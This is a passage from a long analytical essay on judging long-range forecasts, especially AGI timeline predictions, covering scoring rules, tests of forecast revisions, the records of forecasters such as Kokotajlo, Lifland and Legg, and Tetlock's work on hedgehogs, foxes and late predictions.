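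No such score can distinguish between forecasters who disagree only about what comes after the cut-off. If one person expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2060, but both gave it a 2% chance of arriving before the end of 2026, both score ln 0.98 if it hasn't arrived by then. Jonkers and colleagues prove that even their strictest scores can identify the true distribution only for the period that observers might have seen.

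Their method and Yanagisawa's also assume that the cut-off has nothing to do with when the event happens, apart from what the forecasters' background information explains. Medical studies often end on a set calendar date, but AI reviews are less regular. Someone who decides to grade the optimists after a disappointing model release, or the sceptics after a famous proof, has chosen the cut-off partly by the result. Organisers may also retire a benchmark because models are close to solving it, and a judge who then treats its last day as an ordinary cut-off will favour forecasts of late dates. Announcing the review dates in advance is safer.

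A smaller problem arises when a forecast gives probabilities for whole years and the review falls partway through one. If someone gave 2026 a 20% chance and the review is in June, the judge has to decide how much of the 20% belongs to the months already past. Yanagisawa shows that the extended scores need this kind of information about the true distribution, which nobody has. Some methods estimate it from the forecast under review, but Jonkers and colleagues found in experiments that scores which do this can rank a worse forecast above the true distribution. The judge can avoid the problem by reviewing the forecast at the end of December.

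Survival analysts also use the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs of events that a forecaster put in the right order. It ignores timing almost completely, so someone who ordered ten AI milestones correctly but dated them all ten years late would get a perfect score. Knowing how well someone predicted the order may be useful, but the C-index gives forecasters no reason to be honest about dates, and Yanagisawa lists its popular variants among the measures that aren't proper. *Position* (2025) sets a demanding standard for the alternatives, under which the true distribution should have the best expected score whatever the pattern of cut-offs.

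### Credit for being right long in advance

Forecasting an event ten years ahead is harder than forecasting it one year ahead, and more useful to anyone who needs time to prepare. Ordinary tournament scores can hide this difference. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues point out in *Individual foresight* (2025) that the usual method averages a forecaster's Brier scores only from their first prediction onwards. People can therefore improve their scores by waiting until the answer is clearer.

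Suppose the question is whether AI will pass a certain test by the end of 2026, and it does. Cara says 60% every year from 2016 to 2025. The crowd's average forecast starts at 10% in 2016 and rises five points a year to 55% in 2025. Dan makes no forecast until 2023, then says 90% for three years.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Only the years in which each made a forecast | 0.16 | 0.01 |
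| All years, with the crowd's forecast where Dan made none | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| The same, with weights rising in equal steps each year | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The mean daily Brier score fills the gaps with the crowd's forecast, which puts Cara ahead. Schuler and colleagues say forecasters still gain some advantage by waiting, because the crowd improves over time and an absent forecaster is credited with that improvement.

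They propose giving later errors more weight because forecasting gets easier as evidence accumulates, so a late mistake is a worse sign than an early one. They argue that a forecaster who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at the start. They tested several scores on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. They recommended weights that rise linearly, partly because these gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules did. This evidence is indirect because the organisers had picked the superforecasters for their accuracy under the older scores.

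Time weights make sense for a question that lasts a few months, but they seem less suited to long-range AI forecasts because they give the least weight to the years when a warning would have been most useful. Someone who in 2016 correctly forecast a capability, then lost confidence in 2024, may have been lucky, but a planner who acted on the 2016 forecast would still have had ten years to prepare.

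A more direct way to credit early forecasts is to compare each one with what others believed at the time. For each year, the judge divides Cara's probability by the crowd's and takes the natural logarithm, then adds up the results. Cara scores ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 for 2016 and 0.09 for 2025. Her total over the ten years is 7.3, most of it from years when few people agreed with her. Dan's total is 1.8 if he gets zero for the years in which he gave no forecast.

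The total exaggerates the evidence for Cara's skill, though. She held one opinion about one event, and a lucky guess in 2016 that she never reconsidered would have earned the same 7.3. Her credit for being early should count as one success, regardless of how many years it covers.

Subtracting the crowd's score from a forecaster's doesn't change the forecaster's incentives as long as they can't influence the crowd, but dividing by the crowd's score may. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which rescale results so that a baseline gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1, are generally not proper even if the original score is. For skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, but long-range AI forecasters rarely have many.

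### Finding good forecasters before the answers arrive

Tournament organisers would like to identify skill without waiting for every outcome. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters by asking over 100 questions a season, most of which resolved within about nine months, and taking the top 2%. That isn't possible with questions about the 2040s. The paper groups the alternatives into five kinds, ranked roughly by how closely they track skill. Past accuracy comes first and agreement with other forecasters second. Expertise, such as qualifications and publications, comes last, although the public often judges AI forecasters by it.

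*Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) has the same goal, and finds that fuller scoring identifies skilled forecasters sooner. This would be especially valuable for AI, where a forecaster's career may otherwise be nearly over before anyone knows whether their forecasts are reliable.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the missing outcome with a stand-in, usually the crowd's average forecast. The penalty is then the squared distance from that average. In 2018 the crowd's average forecast was 20%, so Cara's 60% would have received a penalty of 0.16, while someone who copied the crowd would have received no penalty.

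A judge can reduce this problem by scoring forecasts against a later consensus. Against the crowd's 55% in 2025, Cara's 2018 forecast gets a penalty of 0.0025 and the crowd's own 2018 forecast gets 0.12. She therefore gets credit in 2025 for being early, a year before the test is passed. But she would get the same credit if hype had moved the crowd towards her and the event never happened, so this method measures the ability to predict opinion as much as the ability to predict AI.

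Intermediate results, where they exist, are a better stand-in for the final outcome. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a September forecast that there will be 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If 10,000 occur in September alone, we can already tell that the forecast is almost certainly too low. The gradings of AI 2027 apply the same idea to revenue, compute and time horizons. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* notes that few questions have such natural checkpoints and that someone has to design them one at a time.

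Comparing forecasters takes many questions, even when the answers come quickly. The same essay cites a Metaculus simulation that compared a perfect forecaster, who always reported the true probability, with one who was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Over 100 questions, the perfect forecaster scored better about 92% of the time. The essay estimates that a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 200 questions, far more than the number of dated AI milestones most forecasters have given probabilities for.

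## What repeated revisions of a date reveal

Scoring rules need an outcome, or at least a review date. But when someone has forecast the same event several times, a judge can look for patterns in the revisions long before the event happens. The standard test comes from Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987).

### When one revision predicts the next

If forecasters already use everything they know, only new information can change their forecasts, and they can't predict the direction of the change. Someone who says 40% today but expects to say 50% next year should say 50% now.

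Write Fₜ for the forecast of a fixed event made at time t, and rₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ for the latest revision. The test is a regression of each revision on the one before:

rₜ = α + βrₜ₋₁ + error

For an efficient forecaster, both α and β are zero. A positive β means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, so the forecaster is taking in news gradually. If β is 0.5, a rise of 10 points will on average be followed by rises of 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20 points, which the forecaster should have moved all at once. A negative β means that the forecaster tends to reverse part of each revision, which suggests overreaction.

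Professional forecasters do badly on this test. Nordhaus ran 51 versions of it on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* examined about 1,200 adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed information slowly, as they would if they wanted to avoid large, sudden changes. Moving a date by 20 years overnight looks erratic, so a forecaster may spread the change over three years to seem thoughtful, leaving everyone who relies on the forecast with the wrong date in the meantime.

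### Why a rational forecaster's date can keep receding

Nordhaus's test works for averages and probabilities, but not for the median date of an event that hasn't happened yet. That date can keep slipping even if the forecaster is unbiased, though people often take the slipping as proof of bias.

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, and everyone knows it. The chance that it happens within n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches one half after 13.5 years, so the median date is 13.5 years away. If the event doesn't happen this year, the median date will still be 13.5 years away next year.

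| Forecast made at the start of | Median date | Chance of the event before 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Mid-2039 | 64% |
| 2027 | Mid-2040 | 62% |
| 2031 | Mid-2044 | 54% |
| 2036 | Mid-2049 | 40% |

The date slips by ten years in ten years, and the forecaster has made no error at all.

The probability that the event happens by a fixed date is a better quantity to test, because today's figure equals the weighted average of what the forecaster may say next year. In this example, the probability given in 2026 is 64.2%. It has a 95% chance of falling to 62.3% the next year and a 5% chance of rising to 100%, for a weighted average of 64.2%.

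Even this needs care, because a judge who looks before the event sees only the falls. They are 1.89 points, then 1.99, then 2.09, each about 5% larger than the last. Nordhaus's regression would fit them perfectly with a slope of 1.05, and a flawless forecaster would fail the test. Economists seldom have this problem because growth figures for each quarter arrive on schedule. For AI, the judge should first work out how far a year without the event should have lowered the probability. If the forecaster gave probability p to the event by the fixed date, including h for the year that has just passed, the new figure should be

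(p − h) / (1 − h)

and only the difference between this and the forecaster's actual new figure counts as a revision.

If nobody knows the yearly chance, each year without the event is also evidence that the chance is low, so the date should recede even faster. A report on AGI timing by Open Philanthropy develops rules for this kind of learning, with Laplace's rule of succession as a special case. Under one such rule, a yearly chance that starts at 1/N falls to 1/(n + N) after n years without the event. A 5% chance, for example, falls to 3.3% after ten years. The median wait grows from 19 years to 29, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes.

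### "Always twenty years away"

The best-known complaint about AI forecasts is that human-level AI has been 20 years away for as long as people have been predicting it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gave this some support in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Over a third of the 95 dated predictions they collected put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, later corrected and reanalysed the data. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions of years remaining until AI, which fits the complaint. But the six predictions from before 1980 seemed to put AI fewer years away than later ones did.

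These data consist mostly of single predictions by different people, so they can't show that anyone revised their forecast badly. The people who publish dates are also unusual. AI Impacts found that they expected AI earlier than survey respondents with similar backgrounds did.

Repeatedly predicting that human-level AI is 20 years away can be rational. If the chance of its arrival is a steady 3.4% per year, the median arrival date stays 20 years away for as long as it hasn't arrived. If that had been the true chance since the field began in 1956, there would still have been a 14% chance of no human-level AI by 2012.

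A more serious criticism is that the predicted wait should have grown. Someone who in 1956 expected AI in 20 years, and who then learned only from its absence by the rule above, would have put it 76 years away by 2012. To stay at 20, a forecaster needed enough evidence of progress to offset 56 years without success. There was some progress, such as vastly faster computers, but judging whether it was enough requires looking at AI research as well as the pattern of dates.

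### Two forecasters who changed direction twice

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, have left unusually full records of their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI up to January 2026. The April 2026 row below applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

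| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

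The early entries in the table are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The project guessed that these probabilities implied medians of 2070 and 2050. His probability, which is what a judge should test, rose by ten percentage points, but the table shows this as a 20-year change. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which might not arrive at the same time as AGI.

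The passage of time explains only part of the delays in 2025. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, nine months without it would have moved the median by only nine months. Lifland's median moved about three and a half years later, partly because the team had corrected its forecasting model and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down.

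Both forecasters then reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. By April 2026, Kokotajlo thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland and colleagues moved the medians again, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Part of the August change may come from a change in the question, since they now specified that their forecasts assumed progress as fast as technically feasible.

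The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Three months earlier, Lifland had given even odds that an automated coder, a much easier milestone, would arrive by January 2030. A forecaster who gets surprising news should revise the forecast all at once, and one who spread the change over the next two years would fail Nordhaus's test.

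Whether Kokotajlo's revisions pass the test overall depends on one pair of changes. His medians changed nine times between 2018 and April 2026, which gives eight pairs of successive changes. Regressing each change on the one before gives a slope of 0.52, which would suggest slow updating. The slope falls to 0.05 without the first pair, two 20-year changes that rest on rough conversions.

Looking only at the direction of the changes is not much better. With August and November added, the date moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times, so the direction reversed twice in ten opportunities. Coin tosses would produce two or fewer reversals about 5% of the time. However, three of the four moves to a later date, between August 2025 and January 2026, could easily be one change of mind that Kokotajlo reported three times. Counting them as one move raises the probability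 to about 14%.

A longer record would help, but if the true slope were 0.3, a judge would need nearly 70 revisions, or about 17 years of quarterly updates, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) suggests pooling revisions across several events when each series is short. Pooling helps less across AI milestones, whose forecast dates tend to move together, or across Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model.

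Medians also hide changes in the shape of a forecast. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. The same evidence made it safer to extrapolate METR's fairly fast trend, which was a reason to raise the probability of reaching that point by 2033, though the author thought other considerations outweighed it. Still, one piece of news can push the probabilities for two dates in opposite directions, and a judge who sees only a median will miss this. Forecasters who want others to check their updating should publish probabilities for the same few calendar dates every time.

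### Metaculus and the LEAP panel

The crowd on Metaculus moved its forecast earlier by more than Lifland did. Benjamin Todd noted in his 2025 review of AGI forecasts for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the crowd's estimate had gone from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five. At the end of 2024, the crowd gave AGI a 50% chance by 2031.

Such a long slide doesn't necessarily mean that people update slowly, because a crowd can produce one even if every active member updates perfectly. People who forecast once and never return leave old numbers in the average, which then responds to news gradually as others revise. The membership also changes, and newcomers who joined after ChatGPT may have moved the date without anyone changing their mind.

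The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this second problem by asking the same people again. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who predicted in mid-2025, and again in April or May 2026, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The year is fixed, so the answers don't drift just because the panellists are nine months closer to an unknown date.

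The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between them. The superforecasters' larger rise fits Todd's finding in October 2026 that they had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than experts had. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

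One revision per person can't show whether revisions predict each other. If all 264 answers rose because of the same impressive models, they reflect a single piece of news. A third round would be much more informative. If the people who raised their answers most in 2026 tended to raise them again, they probably didn't raise them enough the first time. In 2026 the panel also gave dates for AGI (medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives this century), but there is no earlier round to compare them with.

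### A date that has hardly moved

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, is known for predicting AGI around 2028 since long before the current boom. The blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported his forecast as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and gave it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the most likely date) of 2025. Patel read this prediction back to him in October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Legg replied that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, and that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

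The 2011 wording doesn't give a median of 2028. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its median lies between the mode and the mean:

median wait = (mean wait² × mode wait)^(1/3)

In Legg's log-normal forecast, the mean wait from the end of 2011 was 16 years and the mode 13, which gives a median of 14.9 years, or about the start of 2027. His forecasts were not entirely consistent. In an interview that same year, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, whereas the log-normal would put the 90% date around 2036.

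Even so, the 2023 figure closely fits the 2011 distribution, which gave AGI about a 26% chance of arriving by October 2023. Ruling out the dates before then leaves a 50% chance by the end of 2028, the same figure Legg gave Patel. Twelve years without AGI had moved the median later by nearly two years, as they should have, and everything else that happened in the field had no net effect on it.

This makes sense only if AI developed roughly as Legg had expected, and he told Patel that it had. He had thought that in the 2020s it would become possible to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would start to unlock AGI.

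Legg's later statements concern "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after minimal AGI. Minimal AGI is close to the definition he gave Patel. But if "human-level" meant full AGI in 2009, his predicted date has moved later, to between 2031 and 2034.

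Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Under the 2011 distribution, the chance for the 13 months that remained would have been only about 15%. So Legg, who was known for keeping his forecast steady, has revised it a lot, unless he now has an easier milestone in mind.

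Legg's record is hard to weigh because people noticed it only after 2028 had begun to look plausible. Many people published dates for human-level AI in the 2000s, and a few would have picked the late 2020s and kept that forecast whether or not they had good reasons.

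## When being right but early or late deserves credit

The date in Legg's forecast, 2028, has not arrived yet. When a forecast's date passes without the event, the forecaster often says the event is still coming. Philip Tetlock calls this the off-on-timing defence. It is sometimes correct, but anyone whose prediction has failed can use it.

### How experts responded to failed predictions

Tetlock studied these replies in a project that ran for almost 20 years and led to his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars and economic growth. When he followed up after the outcomes were known, many experts whose forecasts had failed said that the event would happen eventually. Others used the close-call defence, saying that the predicted outcome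 had almost happened. In his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock described experts on the Iraq War who were making both excuses at the time.

The experts who relied on these defences most were "hedgehogs", Tetlock's term (from an essay by Isaiah Berlin) for people who explain many things with one big theory. "Foxes" draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Hedgehogs also revised their beliefs much less than foxes did after a failed forecast. Tetlock compared each revision with the one that Bayes' theorem prescribes, which depends on how much more likely the outcome was under a rival's view than under the expert's own. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, hedgehogs made 19% of the prescribed revision after a wrong forecast, and foxes made 59%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes 60%.

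The gap between 19% and 80% can make an expert with a mediocre record confident. Suppose a hedgehog and a fox each start out 50% sure of a theory. Each correct forecast should double the odds that the theory is true, and each wrong one should halve them, so after one of each they should be back at 50%. The fox ends up almost exactly there, but the hedgehog ends up at 60%. After five correct forecasts and five wrong ones, taken alternately, the hedgehog is 87% sure of the theory, even though it has done no better than its rival.

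Experts have a reasonable objection to this comparison. Learning that an event nearly happened may call for a smaller revision than learning only that it didn't happen. To find out how much this matters, Tetlock tried giving experts credit for their near misses.

### Partial credit for near misses

A judge can give partial credit by recording a near miss as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hedgehog gave 90% to an event that didn't happen by its deadline, and a fox gave it 60%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.36. If the judge accepts the hedgehog's claim of a near miss and records the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, the hedgehog's score improves to 0.36, level with the fox's. But scoring the fox against the same 0.3 improves its score too, to 0.09. With the same allowance for both, their scores are equal only if the judge records 0.75, which treats an event that didn't happen as three-quarters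 true.

Tetlock's results were similar. Credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap in accuracy. Tetlock also adjusted for question difficulty, for disputes about what had happened, and for experts who said they had made "the right mistake" by erring toward caution, and he tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true. None of these adjustments plausibly made the hedgehogs as accurate as the foxes.

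The gap between foxes and hedgehogs was moderately large. The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* quotes the book's accuracy scores: 0.015 for foxes, −0.025 for hedgehogs and −0.01 for random guessing. Simple extrapolation of each case's recent trend scored 0.025 to 0.035, better than either group of experts.

Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that almost none of the experts who used the close-call defence for themselves offered it to rivals whose predictions had failed.

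The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. This suggests that many hedgehogs knew something useful but exaggerated it in different directions. It is a good reason to consult several people with strong opposing theories, but not to excuse any one of them for getting a date wrong.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

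Some hedgehogs complained that the questions, most of which covered five years or less, were too short-term to test their theories. They said irreversible trends would prove them right in the long run. Collins points out that hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few could be right about those trends.

Tetlock had asked a smaller group about longer periods, and by 2022 he could score their answers. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly declare itself one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 forecasters specialized in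 nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 forecasters specialized in border disputes.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: always stating the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
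| Borders: always stating the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base rates come from what later happened, so no forecaster could have known them at the time. Over 25 years, proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, so they weren't simply alarmists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the researchers' reply to commentators, reports that this advantage held across the whole probability scale.

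Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that proliferation is so technical that even well-informed outsiders miss important things. If so, expertise may help more with forecasts of what AI systems can do than with forecasts of how governments will react, but two subjects are very little evidence for a general rule. The study was small, the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects that gave forecasters a fair chance, and participants had only about a minute per country.

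Asking about three deadlines lets a judge score a timing error without considering the forecaster's excuses. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so for the 1988 group the correct answers were "no" by 1993, "no" by 1998 and "yes" by 2013. Suppose one forecaster had said 60%, 70% and 80%, and another had said 0%, 0% and 10%. The first, who expected the bomb, would have an average Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.27 of the second, who dismissed it. Both had put only 10% on the years between the second and third deadlines, when the test took place, so this result is less unfair than it may seem. Someone who said 10%, 20% and 80% would have scored 0.03.

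Answers for several deadlines also show whether a forecaster can fairly use the off-on-timing defence. Tetlock and colleagues describe people who anchor on their first answer and say, for example, 50%, 60% and 60%, with the last two answers for ten and 25 years. Those answers imply that if the event hasn't happened within ten years, it won't happen in the following 15. A forecaster who gave them and argues after year ten that the event is only late contradicts their own forecast.

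### Scoring history as it might have gone

The 2023 study tested close calls by changing the outcomes and rescoring everyone. It rated only one alternative as moderately plausible, an Iranian bomb between 2008 and 2022. Scoring the forecasts as if that had happened slightly increased the proliferation specialists' advantage, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Adding a larger arms race, in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got the bomb, made everybody's scores much worse and reduced the advantage to 0.36. Assuming that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded made no significant difference to the comparison on borders.

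In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred by 2007, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Nobody knows how likely a war was, so the specialists' good score on this question may be due largely to luck.

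Tetlock and colleagues applied each change to every forecaster, whether it helped or hurt them, to find out how far the ranking depended on chance. This is a better use of near misses than the experts made of them, because an expert who says "it almost happened" is usually asking for one change to one forecast.

### Bets agreed in advance

The study did not settle the argument between sceptics, who think long-range political forecasting is hopeless, and "meliorists", who think some subjects are predictable. Sceptics can say that the proliferation questions were easy, and meliorists can say that the science of border disputes is immature. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that opposing schools agree on a test beforehand and state how likely each result is if their own view is correct.

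In one of their examples, sceptics give a 10% chance that specialists' advantage on forecasts beyond 25 years will exceed 0.3 standard deviations, and meliorists give 50%. If it does, the result favours the meliorists by 5 to 1, and an observer who gave the two sides equal odds should become 83% confident in the meliorists. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptics by 9 to 5, and the observer's confidence in the meliorists should fall only to 36%. The meliorists stand to gain more than they can lose because they made the riskier prediction.

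Reviewers would then keep a "Lakatosian scorecard", named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. They would fail a school that loses its bet and backs out without giving a testable reason, and grade it higher if it explains the loss with a new, risky prediction. An expert could still blame bad timing, but would have to say what the delay implies about something not yet observed.

Two schools of thought have trouble agreeing on a test when both expect the same things for years. AI researchers have agreed on one at least once, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet on whether an AI would win a mathematics medal.

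### What a late event should do to beliefs

The same arithmetic works for events that arrive late. Suppose three views, M, R and T, had assigned these probabilities to some event:

| When the event happens | M | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| In the decade after it | 30% | 5% | 50% |
| Later or never | 10% | 90% | 40% |

M expected the event soon, T expected it in the later decade, and R doubted that it would happen in either period. If it happens in the later decade, M gains on R by 30 to 5, or 6 to 1, and loses to T by 30 to 50, or 3 to 5. M would have gained on R by 12 to 1 if the event had happened before the deadline, so the delay halves M's advantage over R but still leaves M far ahead.

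M can't receive this credit until the event happens. When the deadline passes, all anyone knows is that the event hasn't happened yet. M gave that a probability of 0.40 and R gave it 0.95, so M's odds against R should fall to 0.42 of what they were. If the event then happens in the following decade, M more than regains the loss. Given that the event hadn't happened by the deadline, M's chance for that decade was 0.30/0.40, or 75%, and R's was 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. The ratio of those chances is 14.25, so M's odds against R are now 6 times what they were before the deadline (0.42 × 14.25).

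An observer who began with equal confidence in all three views would revise it as follows:

| Confidence in each view | M | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the deadline passes | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| If the event comes in the next decade | 35% | 6% | 59% |
| If it doesn't | 7% | 64% | 29% |

If the event comes late, M ends up with almost exactly the share it started with, and most of R's share goes to T. M's supporters tend to compare M with R, and its critics tend to compare it with T. Both comparisons are correct, so people who argue about whether M "was right" may only be disagreeing about which comparison to make.

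The result also depends on how sure M was of the date. If M had put 90% before the deadline and only 2% on the decade after, a late event would favor R over M by 5 to 2. Someone that certain of the date gets no credit when the event comes late, even compared with someone who thought it would probably never happen.

### How strict to be about deadlines

The main argument for strict deadlines is that a claim with unlimited tolerance on timing can never be shown wrong. If "AI will soon replace programmers" is still treated as an open prediction ten years after it should have come true, no event can count against it. Vague wording also makes a claim harder to refute. The 2014 paper on tournaments notes that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context. In Tetlock's data, the experts who most often asked for tolerance were also less accurate.

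Deadlines are partly arbitrary, so a forecaster can understand a situation correctly and still miss one. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, just in time for the ten-year questions that Tetlock had asked in 1988. If he had asked about nine years, a forecaster who understood both countries well and predicted the tests would have been marked wrong on both. Strict scoring can also discourage warnings about unlikely events. Tetlock said in his 2007 talk that hedgehogs occasionally get the most far-fetched predictions right, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia. But they also made many far-fetched predictions that failed, including a global depression, and a judge has to count those too.

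Late forecasts seem to deserve credit under four conditions, which follow from the example of M, R and T. The first is that the forecaster states the tolerance in advance. M earned credit for a late event only because M had put 30% on the later decade. A range such as "2030, give or take five years" would also work, though less precisely. A wider range leaves less probability for each decade, which keeps people from claiming unlimited tolerance. Someone who says "some time in the next thousand years" and spreads the probability evenly has put 1% on each decade. If the event comes in the decade after M's deadline, that person loses to R, who gave that decade five times as much probability.

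While the event is still pending, the forecaster should also be able to point to evidence that the predicted mechanism is working. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who each gave North Korea an 18% chance of having the bomb by 2007. One thought the regime had only a 20% chance of surviving but was 90% likely to get the bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving but was only 20% likely to get the bomb if it did. Once it was clear that the regime would survive, their forecasts should have moved to 90% and 20%, so a judge could tell them apart before the 2006 nuclear test.

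Evidence that a forecast's mechanism is working can outweigh a missed deadline. Suppose M had named an intermediate step and given it an 80% chance of happening by the deadline if the event itself was late, while R gave it 20%. If the step has happened, M's odds against R are multiplied by 0.42 for the missed deadline and by 4 for the step, so they rise by a factor of about 1.7. If it hasn't, they fall to about a tenth. M has to name the step beforehand, because one can always find some sign of progress afterwards.

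The claim also needs a time limit, after which it has failed. For M, the end of the later decade is a natural limit, because if the event hasn't happened by then, the evidence favours R by 9 to 1. The forecaster could still turn out to be right in the remaining 10% of cases, but should no longer expect anyone to plan around the claim. AI 2027 sets no such limit for its prediction that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together.

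Finally, rival forecasters have to get the same allowance for timing, whether they were early or late. If someone who predicted an AI capability for 2020 gets credit when it arrives in 2026, so should someone who predicted it for 2032. Forecasters who said "yes, but not for decades" also expected the event, and treating them as if they had denied it makes those who predicted it too early look better than they should.

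The rivals should also include a simple trend. In 1999 the book *Dow 36,000* argued that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, then a little above 10,000, could reach 36,000 within about five years. Tetlock listed this prediction among the hedgehogs' failures in a 2007 talk. The index passed 36,000 in 2021, but that required growth of only about 6% a year, so the late arrival is not evidence for the book's theory that shares were drastically underpriced.

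## Individual long-range predictions since 1957

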